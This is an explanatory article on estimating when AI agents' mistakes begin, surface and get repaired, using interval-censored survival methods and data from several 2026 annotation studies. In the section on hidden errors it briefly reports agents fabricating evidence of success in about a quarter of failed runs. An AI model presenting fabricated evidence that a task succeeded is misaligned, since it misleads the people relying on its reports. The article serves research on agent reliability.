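# Interval-censored error onset in AI agent runs: estimating error and recovery rates when mistakes are noticed late

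## What an agent log shows about a mistake, and what it hides

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as a shell command or a mouse click, and reads the result. The error rate is the probability per step that a run goes wrong when it has been going well, and the recovery rate is the probability per step that a run gets back on track after going wrong. Both would be easy to estimate if logs marked the step where each mistake began, but they usually don't. A mistake can go unnoticed for many steps, and by the time something breaks, the log shows only that the mistake began somewhere between two points in the run. Statisticians call this interval censoring. Medical statisticians have dealt with it for decades, and much of what they have learned also applies to agents.

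### One recorded run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks with automatic tests. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository (a directory whose history the program git keeps). At step 2, the agent ran a command meant to find the repository and change into it. The command failed to change the directory but printed nothing, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. At step 6, it ran two git commands to set up a branch, again got no output, and after that did not reconsider which directory it was in. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory, and no error message appeared. At step 23, it tried to stage its files, and git returned the error "not a git repository".

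The ordered record of a run is its *trajectory*. A *step* is one turn of the agent, consisting of its reasoning, its action and the result. *TrajAudit* (2026), a work on diagnosing failed coding agents, represents a trajectory as a chain $s_0, \eta_1, s_1, \eta_2, s_2, \dots$, where $\eta_t$ is step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the system after it. A log contains plenty about each $\eta_t$, but it may not show whether $s_t$ is still a correct state.

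The *onset*, written $T$, is the step at which the run goes wrong; here $T = 2$. The *surfacing* step, $R$, is the first at which the log shows that something is wrong, here 23. That makes 21 steps from onset to surfacing, a long delay even in this dataset, where around ten is typical. (Zhao and colleagues give 17 for the same run because they count from step 6, after which the run never corrected itself.)

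Human annotators could date the onset to step 2 because they read the whole run, including the ending. Without such a reading, we can only get bounds on the onset from the log. The lower bound comes from the *verified-good step*, $L$, which is the last step after which a *check* showed the run to be correct. A check is any test, replay or review that reveals whether the run is correct at a given step. The onset is one of the steps from $L+1$ to $R$, which make up the *onset interval*. Zhao and colleagues report no passed check before step 23. If the untouched starting state counts as good, then $L = 0$ and the interval is steps 1 to 23, which is every step up to the error message. If the agent had printed its working directory at step 3, the mistake would have shown up there and the interval would have been steps 1 to 3.

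Readers who have the full run can still disagree about where the onset is, because "onset" can mean more than one thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared two definitions on 88 failed multi-agent runs. One was the earliest step at which the state deviated in a way that led to the failure. The other, used in the existing human labels, was the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The two steps coincided in 40 runs. In 37, the deviation came before the labelled step, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained a wrong assumption that an agent acted on at the labelled step. In the remaining 11, the deviation came later. A language model annotated the deviations and there are no human agreement figures, so these counts are approximate. From here on, onset means the step where the state goes wrong,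 even if the visible damage happens at a later step.

An error surfaces when evidence against it appears in the log, whether or not the agent notices. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the trajectory contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. Dating surfacing by the agent's reaction will therefore often give a date that is too late, or no date at all.

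*Recovery* is the removal of an error's effect on the task. The directory run has no recovery up to step 23, but *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that includes one. An agent filling in a flight search selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, types "SEA" there at step 4, recognises the problem at step 5, and reopens the airline's site at step 8 to resume the query. Duan and colleagues date a recovery to the earliest step at which the observed state shows that the error, or the obstruction it caused, is gone. The task may still fail later for another reason.

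### Two states and two rates

In the simplest model, a run is in one of two states before each step, correct or in error. A correct run goes wrong during the step with probability $\varepsilon$, and a run in error returns to a correct state with probability $\rho$. Neither probability depends on the step number or on how long the run has been in its current state. *Discrete-time, discrete-state multistate Markov models from the perspective of algebraic statistics* (2026) presents this chain as an extension of the plain survival model, which allows failure but not recovery. *MTTR-A* (2025) also describes multi-agent systems as alternating between stable and recovery periods.

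Waiting times follow directly. For the first error to fall on step $t$, the run has to stay correct for $t-1$ steps and then slip:

$$P(T = t) = (1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\,\varepsilon .$$

This is the geometric distribution. One step always passes, and with probability $1-\varepsilon$ the wait then starts again, so the mean $m$ satisfies $m = 1 + (1-\varepsilon)m$, which gives $m = 1/\varepsilon$. The same argument gives a mean of $1/\rho$ steps from onset to recovery. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the first error comes at step 50 on average, but half of all runs have gone wrong by step 35, because a few very long clean runs raise the average.

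A constant $\varepsilon$ is a convenient assumption, but probably false in detail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the continuous version of this assumption about whole tasks. It assumes a constant hazard (the chance of failing next, given no failure so far) because a task consists of steps, each of which could end the attempt. Later analyses of such data concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data cannot support that conclusion, because a group of tasks with different constant hazards can produce a curve with a falling hazard. The same thing can happen with logs when runs on easy and hard tasks are pooled. The runs on hard tasks go wrong first, so those still correct at step 40 are mostly on easy tasks, and $\varepsilon$ seems to drop with step number even though it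 is constant within every run.

If the state were visible before and after every step, estimating the rates would be a matter of counting:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\text{moves from correct to error}}{\text{steps begun in the correct state}}, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{\text{moves from error to correct}}{\text{steps begun in error}} .$$

The denominators count only the steps at risk, meaning those at which the event could occur. Suppose a batch of runs contains 2,000 steps that began in the correct state, 40 of which went wrong, and 300 steps that began in error, 30 of which ended in recovery. Then $\hat\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\hat\rho = 0.1$, so recovery takes ten steps from onset on average. Dividing the 40 errors by all 2,300 steps would underestimate the error rate, though only slightly here, because a run already in error cannot leave the correct state.

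The directory run shows how much the estimates depend on the onset. If we assume the agent starts out correct and know that $T = 2$, the run has two steps at risk of error, with one error, followed by 21 steps at risk of recovery (3 to 23), with no recovery. If we instead date the mistake to step 23, where the message appeared, the run has 23 steps at risk of error and none at risk of recovery. The wrong date moves 21 steps from the recovery rate's denominator to the error rate's, which is how a guessed onset distorts both rates.

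### The hidden part of an error

Time in error has two phases. In the *hidden phase*, from onset to surfacing, the run is wrong but the log looks normal. In the *surfaced phase*, after surfacing, the log contains evidence of the error. The surfacing rate $\sigma$ is the chance per step that a hidden error becomes visible. A run that passes through both phases and recovers goes from correct to hidden with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, from hidden to surfaced with probability $\sigma$, and from surfaced back to correct with probability $\rho$, now counted from surfacing.

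An agent can also correct a mistake without noticing it. If the agent in the directory run had changed into the repository at step 5 for some unrelated reason, the mistake would have ended before it did any harm and before anything in the log pointed to it. Such a *silent repair* complicates estimation because neither the error nor the recovery is counted.

Splitting the error state also makes "the recovery rate" ambiguous unless the starting point is given. In the flight search, recovery took five steps from onset and three from the step where the agent recognised the problem, so one recovery gives a rate of 0.2 per step at risk from onset, or 0.33 from recognition. *MTTR-A* breaks recovery time down into detection, decision and execution, so its total includes the time before the error is noticed. Duan and colleagues annotate onset, recognition and recovery separately, and 172 of their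 725 recoveries have no observable recognition point. In one of their examples, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has the information it needs, then picks the right product. The 172 should not all be read as silent repairs, because an annotator can see redundant browsing in the log whether or not the agent ever acknowledges it.

### Censoring and likelihood

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for incomplete dates. An event is *interval-censored* if it happened at an unknown time between two known times, and *right-censored* if it had not happened by the time observation ended. *Right truncation* is a worse problem because some cases are missing from the data entirely. They enter only after a second event, and that event came too late.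 A team that collects runs from error reports has right-truncated data, because mistakes still unnoticed when collection stops are left out.

Of the 1,403 errors that Duan and colleagues annotated, 678 had not recovered by the end of the trace. Their main measure of recovery, the share of errors that recovered, treats those 678 alike, though an error with two steps of log left had far less opportunity to recover than one with forty. A recovery rate per step would account for this difference. For their timing analysis, they used the 666 recoveries with an identifiable onset and recovery step and left out the other 59. This is sensible for summarizing typical recovery speeds, but a recovery whose timing is only partly known still gives some information about the recovery rate $\rho$.

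Medical studies face much the same problem. In *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data*, Spreafico, Rueten-Budde and colleagues (2026) work with data from 2,232 patients who had surgery for soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer that can spread to distant organs. Doctors look for metastases at scheduled follow-up visits, which correspond to the checks in an agent run. When an X-ray finds metastases, they appeared after the last clear X-ray, at $L$, and no later than the first positive one, at $R$. A patient who dies some months after a clear X-ray may or may not have developed metastases in between, just as a run that stops some steps after its last passed check may or may not have gone wrong. Earlier studies that Spreafico and colleagues review found that ignoring the visit schedule biases the estimated rates. The medical model doesn't allow patients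 to go from diseased back to healthy, but an agent can repair its mistake, so a passed check shows that the run is correct at that point, not that it was correct all along.

Using such partial dates without inventing full ones takes the idea of *likelihood*. The likelihood of a candidate value of $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the model, with that value, would produce the data at hand; maximum likelihood picks the value that makes this probability largest. With every state visible, $n$ errors in $N$ steps at risk have likelihood $\varepsilon^n(1-\varepsilon)^{N-n}$. Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives $n/\varepsilon = (N-n)/(1-\varepsilon)$, hence $\hat\varepsilon = n/N$, the count from before. The gain is that the recipe still works when the dates are incomplete, because each run contributes the probability of whatever its log does establish. For the first error in a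 run, leaving recovery aside:

- an onset seen exactly at step $t$ contributes $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\varepsilon$;
- a run still correct at its last check, after step $c$, contributes $(1-\varepsilon)^{c}$;
- an onset somewhere in steps $L+1$ to $R$ contributes $(1-\varepsilon)^{L} - (1-\varepsilon)^{R}$, the sum of the geometric probabilities over the interval.

The directory run, with $L = 0$ and $R = 23$, contributes $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{23}$. This is about 0.37 at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and keeps rising until $\varepsilon = 1$, so a run with no passed check cannot bound the error rate from above. An upper bound has to come from passed checks. The interval formula also assumes that the timing of checks does not depend on the error, as with clinic appointments fixed in advance. When an error surfaces by itself, the surfacing step depends on the onset, so the calculation must also include $\sigma$.

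### Where the estimators come from

*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a standard survival model, which describes the time until an event, for agents, but it labels its survival curves for different risk levels as hypothesis. Other studies have fitted models to real agent data, but for different questions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates survival curves for the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode, with right censoring at step 20. The log records that step exactly, so the data are not interval-censored. Ruiqi Zhao's analysis concerns success on whole tasks. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) fits three hidden states, with success rates of 0.95, 0.66 and 0.16, but infers them from sequences of benchmark outcomes and not from the steps of a run.

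The most similar work is *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), whose software groups the steps of agent traces into clusters of similar behaviour and counts the moves between clusters, much like the two-state estimator above. For runs cut off early, it counts the moves seen before the cut. On seven controlled test frameworks, its predicted success curves stayed within 0.053 of those in held-out runs. But its states are types of behaviour visible in the trace, such as "plan" or "tool result". A planning step based on a false belief about the working directory would be put in the same cluster as a sound one.

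Seven searches of arXiv, with results up to November 2026, found no study that fits interval-censored models, or models of states seen only at occasional checks, to the trajectories of AI agents. Such studies may have been published elsewhere. So far, the evidence that these estimators perform well comes from patient data and simulations, so the case for using them on agent logs depends on how closely checks on an agent resemble clinic visits.

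## How long mistakes stay hidden in recorded agent runs

The mistake in the directory run stayed hidden for 21 steps. Four annotation studies from 2026 give some idea of how common such delays are and how often agents recover. In each study, people or language models read recorded runs and marked the steps where something went wrong. The results are a rough guide to the size of $\varepsilon$, $\sigma$ and $\rho$, but the studies use different definitions of when a mistake starts and what counts as recovering from it, so their figures usually can't be combined in one calculation.

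### The runs and their labels

Zhao and colleagues ran seven models on Terminal-Bench, each in three scaffolds (software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results). After filtering, they had 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read every failed run and set the final labels. Their weighted kappa for timing was at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both had seen the same draft, which may have increased their agreement.

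*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes TRAVERSE, a benchmark built from 2,518 labelled runs. Of these, 1,851 were on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on bioinformatics. Two people looked for the first mistake in each run, and their agreement on the exact step had a kappa of 0.73. Language models then judged whether the agent ever noticed the mistake.

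The other two studies are smaller. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate their 95 failed multi-agent runs, 88 of which came from the public collection Who&When. Their step numbers need some caution because even the best language-model judge that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact first mistake in fewer than a third of software and terminal runs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three students mark every wrong step in 50 failed runs from Who&When and a second collection, AgentDebugBench, and counted a step as an error only if all three marked it. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 for spotting errors and 0.38 for deciding what became of them.

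The samples also overlap. Zhao and colleagues took 71% of their runs from CodeTracer, a public collection of agent traces that Rahman and colleagues also used, and the two smaller studies both use Who&When. When two of these studies agree, that may be because they include some of the same runs.

Most of the models in these studies are no longer current. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Devstral 2. Their developers have since released newer models that supersede at least the first six. The software and terminal runs in TRAVERSE's source data come from five of the same models. The bioinformatics runs come from later models, up to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. Who&When and AgentDebugBench both date from 2025, so the models they used are at least that old. Delays in current agents could be shorter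 or longer than those below.

### When mistakes begin

| Study | Start of the mistake | End of the delay | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Decisive error: the one that determined the failure, identified in hindsight | First observable sign of the error | Return to a path that leads to success |
| Wang and colleagues | Origin: the earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure | Final output, or end of the run | Removal of the wrong state |
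| Rahman and colleagues | First mistake: the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time | No delay measured | The run solves the task |
| Qi and colleagues | Every local error, plus one critical error per run: the earliest whose correction would have avoided the failure | No delay measured | A later step revisits the error and corrects it |

Mistakes often begin early. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the median decisive error came at step 7. Rahman and colleagues, who number steps from zero, also found the median first mistake at step 7 in failed terminal runs, but at step 14 in software repair and 2.5 in the much shorter bioinformatics runs. In Who&When, Wang and colleagues put the median origin of the error 18% of the way through the run.

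Qi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 486 failed runs on customer-service and software tasks, where critical errors often fall in the middle or later part of the run instead. Agents on those tasks spend the early steps gathering information and make their important decisions afterwards.

One of those runs shows how much the definition matters. An airline customer asks an agent to change two flights and upgrade them if the upgrade costs no more than $200. At step 9, the agent ignores the customer's preferred departure times when it searches for flights, but it still finds a suitable one in the next turn. At step 13, it leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin class for the whole booking. Payments then fail until the agent transfers the customer to a person. Human annotators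 chose step 25 as the critical error, but the first error of any kind is at step 9.

The measured length of the hidden phase also depends on whether annotators use hindsight. In the directory run, Zhao and colleagues date the decisive error to step 2. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if the agent had enough evidence to know better. Under that rule, an annotator could reasonably choose step 6, where two git commands printed nothing and the agent still didn't check where it was. That would shorten the hidden phase in the same log from 21 steps to 17.

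The choice between counting critical errors and counting local ones affects the error rate even more than it affects the delay. The 50 runs that Qi and colleagues annotated contain 50 critical errors but 381 local ones, so an error rate based on local errors could be more than seven times as high. Some of that difference is double counting, because one wrong belief can produce several wrong steps. In the airline run, their diagnostic software flagged 15 conflicts but grouped them into nine separate errors.

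Rahman and colleagues found that in terminal runs, 5.3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of steps that followed a wrong one. Wrong steps therefore cluster together, but these figures don't measure how long a run stays in error, because the labels describe individual steps. An agent can take a sensible step while its earlier mistake is still in place, and only 19% of the terminal runs with a mistake went on to solve the task. Treating the figures as the rates in the two-state model would give $\varepsilon = 0.053$ and $\rho = 1 - 0.581 = 0.419$, which would wrongly imply that agents recover in 2.4 steps on average.

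### How long mistakes stay hidden

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the later point of *lock-in*, after which the agent never corrected course, and the first observable sign of the error, if there was one. The sign can come before or after lock-in. The median is step 7 for the decisive error, around step 12 for lock-in and around step 16 for the first sign. The typical delay of around ten steps comes from comparing the decisive error with the first sign.

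A difference between medians isn't a median delay, and the same data show how far apart the two can be. Subtracting 7 from 12 suggests that agents had five steps to fix a decisive error before lock-in. When the annotators measured the gap within each run, the median was one step. Suppose five runs have these values:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 13 | 9 |
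| C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 21 | 1 |

The median error is at step 7, the median lock-in is at step 12, and the median gap is 1 step. The first two medians come from different runs (C and D), so subtracting them doesn't give the gap in any particular run. The mean gap, however, equals the mean lock-in step minus the mean error step if both means cover the same runs. In the real data, 39% of decisive errors locked in immediately, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

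The median delay of 16 until the first observable sign covers only the 72% of failed runs that contained one. It leaves out roughly 330 runs in which the error never showed, whereas the median of 7 for the decisive error covers all 1,184. Leaving out the runs with no sign makes delays look shorter, because the longer an error takes to surface, the more likely the run is to end first.

We can see the size of this effect in the simple model. Suppose hidden errors surface with probability $\sigma = 0.06$ per step, which means an average delay of $1/0.06 \approx 16.7$ steps, and every run ends 20 steps after its error. The share of errors that surface in time is

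$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 0.71,$$

which is close to the 72% in the real data. Among those that do surface, the average delay is

$$\frac{1}{0.06} - \frac{20 \times 0.94^{20}}{1 - 0.94^{20}} \approx 8.5 \text{ steps}.$$

Estimating $\sigma$ only from errors with a visible sign gives $1/8.5 \approx 0.12$, twice the true value. The correction must also include the hidden steps of the silent runs. Real runs vary in length and $\sigma$ probably isn't constant, so this example only illustrates how large the bias can be.

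Some errors stay hidden because the agent's own checks miss them. In another Terminal-Bench run, an agent had to create a shared directory at a specified location. It saw a message that `sudo` wasn't installed, wrongly concluded that it lacked permission, and eventually created the directory inside its home folder. It then checked the permissions there and found them correct. Agents can also hide a failure by fabricating evidence of success. Zhao and colleagues found such fabrications in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of them began at or after lock-in.

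Wang and colleagues report delays with a median of 5.5 steps, a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126. A few very long runs pull the mean up. The median delay also differed greatly between the two agent systems in Who&When. It was 18 steps for Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder, and 5 for CaptainAgent, whose runs are much shorter. The kind of mistake seems to matter less. The median delay was 5 steps for fabricated facts, 6 for wrong decisions and 8.5 for misread observations, though the last figure comes from only ten runs.

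None of these figures estimates the length of the hidden phase, because Wang and colleagues measure the delay until the final output or the end of the run, and evidence against the error often appears much earlier. In 32 of the 95 runs, the log already contained such evidence when the mistake occurred, so the error surfaced at once and the whole delay belongs to the surfaced phase. In 27 other runs, nothing in the log contradicted the error before the failure.

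A run can also end for reasons that have little to do with the mistake. In 55% of the annotated Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The delay in these runs therefore depends partly on when the filter triggered. A similar problem arises because Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 runs that crashed or never finished, which they acknowledge could bias their results. If long runs were more likely to time out, the missing runs may include some of the longest delays.

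### How often agents recover

After a first mistake, 30.5% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied went on to solve the task. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. Qi and colleagues found that agents later repaired 205 of 331 non-critical errors (62%), even though every run in their sample failed.

These figures measure different things, and neither is an upper or lower bound on the other. If an agent fixes its first mistake and then fails because of a second one, Rahman and colleagues count no recovery, while Qi and colleagues count a repair. If a run solves the task with the original mistake still in place because nothing later depends on it, Rahman and colleagues count a recovery, but Qi and colleagues don't count a repair.

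The 62% also excludes the 50 critical errors, which by definition contributed to the failure. Counting them as unrepaired lowers the share to 54%. An error counts as repaired only if a later step explicitly returns to it, so an accidental fix that the agent never notices would not count.

The 30.5% is an average over very different tasks. Agents solved 72% of software tasks after a first mistake but only 19% of terminal tasks, and about three times as many terminal runs contained a mistake. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been about 46%. Rahman and colleagues think the difference comes from feedback, because a failing software test can expose an error that the agent missed in its own reasoning. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference within either group: agents solved 76% of software tasks whether or not they had noticed, and 18% of terminal tasks when they had,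 compared with 16% when they hadn't. Rahman and colleagues describe these recovery and detection findings as directional, since the samples are smaller than those behind their main results.

The first-mistake figures also exclude 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, in which annotators found no single step where things went wrong. These runs are hard to fit into any model that assumes an error starts at a definite point. An analyst could exclude them too, but the error rate would cover only failures with a clear starting point.

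Samples of failed runs have the opposite gap, because they miss errors that agents fixed before succeeding. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of their 610 successful runs, or about 433, had recovered from at least one error. Adding the 1,184 failed runs gives 1,617 runs with an error, 27% of which recovered. Rahman and colleagues found a roughly equivalent figure of 19% for terminal tasks, although the two studies define errors differently. The failed runs alone would include no recoveries from a decisive error, since a decisive error is one that led to failure.

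Wang and colleagues found that agents responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong state. This result has the same problem, because the annotators were looking for faults whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any fault that an agent fully repaired in time. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than the human label did. In most of these, the labelled step was a real error that the agents had fixed, and a different error caused the failure.

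The most useful figure on recovery speed comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts. If the recovery rate $\rho$ were constant, a median of five steps would mean $(1-\rho)^5 = 0.5$, so $\rho$ would be about 0.13 per step. This estimate is probably too high because it leaves out the runs that ended before the agent recovered.

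Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair, because continuing past the usual length rarely helps. The two medians don't establish this. Suppose every agent has a 10% chance of recovering at each step and 20 steps left. Successful repairs will take 7.2 steps on average and failed ones will all take 20, even though the chance of recovering at the next step never changes. To show that continuing rarely helps, we would need the recovery rate among runs still in error after five, ten or fifteen steps.

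Successful and failed runs also differed in how agents reacted to signs of trouble. These signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one sign before lock-in, the point at which recovery became impossible, in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. The 92% must refer to runs that contained a sign, since it is larger than 74%. Better reactions may well explain part of the gap, but the time available to respond also differed. Failed runs had a median of only one step between the decisive error and lock-in, while successful runs never locked in, so their agents had the whole run to respond.

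## Bounding the step where the mistake began

The procedure for turning a log into an onset interval has four parts:

1. Decide what counts as "wrong" before reading the runs.
2. Find the surfacing step $R$, the first step whose result shows evidence of the error.
3. Find $L$, the latest step before $R$ after which a check showed the run to be correct.
4. Record the onset as one of the steps from $L+1$ to $R$.

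The definition of "wrong" has to specify whether a false belief counts as an error. For Rahman and colleagues, a wrong step must commit the agent to something, be wrong on the evidence available at the time, and lead away from every path that could still solve the task. The annotators for *TrajAudit* marked a step only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, so a wrong hypothesis didn't count while the agent was still exploring several. Either rule can work, but the checks have to match it. In the directory run, the agent was wrong about its location from step 2 but didn't write its first page until step 7. A check for misplaced files would have passed after step 6, so it can't set $L$ if false beliefs count as errors.

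The sign that sets $R$ must be evidence of an actual error, so a test that fails because the agent hasn't written the feature yet doesn't count. The interval includes $R$ itself because an agent can make a mistake and get the error message in the same step.

Numbering also matters, because confusing the last good state with the first wrong action would shift every interval by one step. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. It describes a task in which a model reads a run up to the point where an error becomes visible and names the earlier screen the agent should return to. Screen $k$ is what the agent saw before action $k$, so if the model names screen $k$, that screen is the last good state and action $k$ is the onset.

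### Six runs

The six invented runs below all start from a state that someone has verified.

| Run | What the record shows | $L$ | $R$ | Onset interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All tests pass after step 10. An error message appears at step 18. | 10 | 18 | 11–18 |
| B | Nobody runs a check. An error message appears at step 9. | 0 | 9 | 1–9 |
| C | All tests pass after step 12. Nothing looks wrong before the run ends at step 30, but the final tests fail. | 12 | none | 13–30 |
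| D | All tests pass after step 15. Nothing looks wrong before the run ends at step 25, and nobody tests the result. | 15 | none | after 15, if at all |
| E | The login test passes after step 4 and fails at step 20. The search test passes after step 11 and fails at step 14. | 4 and 11 | 20 and 14 | 5–20 and 12–14 |
| F | All tests pass after step 6. The login test passes again after step 16. The search test fails at step 22. | 6 | 22 | 7–22 |

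In run A, the agent could also have made a mistake at step 4 and fixed it by step 10. The interval is still right for the error that surfaced at step 18, because the run was correct after step 10 and wrong by step 18.

Run B's interval reaches back to the first step, as in the directory run. This depends on the verified start, because if the environment was already broken before the agent acted, none of the agent's steps is the onset.

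Run C is a common case. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own. In Run C, the final tests show that the state after step 30 is wrong, which gives the interval an upper end. But the error never surfaced during the run, so the analyst should leave $R$ empty and record the surfacing time as right-censored at step 30. Otherwise the surfacing rate $\sigma$ would count an event that never happened.

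The record for run D has no evidence about the state after step 15, so the analyst should treat the run as correct up to step 15 and right-censor it there. Censoring at step 25 would count ten more steps as error-free without evidence and lower the estimated error rate. If someone had run the final tests and they had passed, $L$ would be 25.

Run E contains two errors, each with its own interval. The first onset in the run lies between steps 5 and 14, because neither error could have started before step 5 and the search error had started by step 14. Before counting two errors, the analyst should check whether one mistake broke both tests. *TrajAudit* avoids the problem by keeping only runs with exactly one failing test, which reduced its collection from 364 runs to 102. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs one answer per run, but an error rate based on the remaining 28% could be far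 from the true rate.

In run F, the test that passes after step 16 covers only part of the state, so it doesn't move $L$. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a work on training software agents, gives an example of how such a test can mislead. An agent rewrites the code that converts data into a storable format. The new version passes the test for the original bug but fails another test that used to pass. For an error that a given test reveals, $L$ should be the last step after which that test passed, by itself or as part of a larger suite.

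### Replaying tests on saved states

An analyst can add checks after a run has ended if the system saved its state at each step. Without saved states, the analyst may be able to rebuild them by rerunning the logged actions, as long as those actions give the same results each time.

*REPOT* (2026), a method for repairing plans written by a language model, uses this kind of replay. It executes a plan one action at a time until the environment rejects an action, then returns the valid actions and the last state they reached. That state could serve as $L$ for errors that the environment rejects. An action can be allowed and still be wrong, so reaching that state doesn't prove that the plan was sound.

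Test suites are similarly limited because most tests for a new feature fail at step 0, before the agent has done anything wrong. The analyst can use only tests that should pass at the step in question. The saved state must also include whatever the error affects. *TrajAudit* defines a state to include the interaction history and tool outputs as well as the code. A copy of the files alone would not show the error in the directory run, because it would leave out the shell's current directory.

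With saved states and a suitable test, *bisection* can narrow an interval quickly. Programmers use the same method to find which change broke a program. Suppose the state is good at the start and bad after step 16. The analyst tests the state after step 8. If it is bad, the onset is in steps 1 to 8; otherwise it is in steps 9 to 16. Each replay halves the interval, from 16 steps to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so four replays find the step. An interval of $n$ steps needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ replays, which is five for the 23 steps of the directory run and seven for 100 steps.

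Bisection lowers the upper end of the onset interval but leaves the surfacing step unchanged. If a replay shows that the directory run was already wrong after step 11, the onset interval becomes steps 1 to 11, but the error still surfaced at step 23.

The method can mislead if the agent recovered partway through the run. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 5, recovers at step 11, goes wrong again at step 14, and gets an error message at step 16. The replays show a bad state after step 8, a good one after step 4, and bad ones after steps 6 and 5. The search returns step 5, which is a real onset, but the error that caused the message began at step 14. If the agent had recovered at step 8 instead, the first replay would have shown a good state, and the search would have ended at step 14 and missed the earlier error.

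Runs like this may be common, because Zhao and colleagues found at least one recovered error in 71% of successful runs. Testing all 15 states between the two ends would find both onsets. If that is impractical, a few extra replays outside the half the search chose would catch some of the recoveries.

One wrong test result also confines the rest of the search to the wrong half. If each result has an independent 95% chance of being correct, all four are correct only 81% of the time.

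### Correcting one step and rerunning

When no test works on a half-finished task, an analyst can rerun the agent from a saved state with one step changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses of failed runs this way. It resets the environment to just before the step identified as the mistake, executes a replacement action, and lets the agent continue alone. The score is the share of several such reruns that complete the task. The diagnosis can change only one action and can't include instructions to the agent, which makes it harder to raise the score by passing the agent a solution.

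*TrajAudit* tests its human labels in a similar way. In a random sample of 30 runs, annotators corrected the marked step without consulting the reference solution, then resumed the agent. All 30 runs succeeded. This shows that the runs were still recoverable just before the marked step, but not that they were free of errors at that point, since the agent may have fixed an earlier mistake after resuming.

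Some of those runs might have succeeded even without the correction, because an agent doesn't do the same thing every time. A rerun with a correction therefore needs a comparison rerun without one. The formal definition in *TrajAudit* doesn't include this comparison. It counts a step as decisive if some replacement for it would lead to success, and it selects the earliest such step. Taken literally, this could select step 1 in many runs, because a good enough first step might prevent a mistake the agent would otherwise make much later.

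*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a design with the missing comparison. Two reruns start from the same saved state, one with the original action and one with an alternative, and the difference in their results measures how much the action mattered. A single pair is very noisy, so the method averages over many. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time with a correction and 40% without it. With ten reruns of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

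$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{10}} \approx 0.22,$$

which is larger than the true difference of 0.2. With 100 of each, it falls to about 0.07.

Testing every step of a 16-step interval with 100 pairs per step would take 3,200 reruns, compared with four replays for bisection. Counterfactual reruns are therefore better suited to confirming one suspected step than to searching a whole interval. When several agents work together, different reruns can also point to different steps, because changing one step changes later prompts, tool results and the coordination between agents (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Who Broke the System?*).

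### Human reviewers and language-model judges

People can find errors that no test covers, such as a misread instruction. The two annotators for *TrajAudit* had a kappa of 0.78 on the exact step before they discussed their differences. If reviewers can't settle a disagreement, the analyst can record an interval that covers both answers, such as steps 12 to 15 if one reviewer picks step 12 and the other picks step 15.

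Language-model judges cost less but make more mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends keeping people involved. It cites a 2025 study of Who&When in which the best automated method found the exact step in 14.2% of runs.

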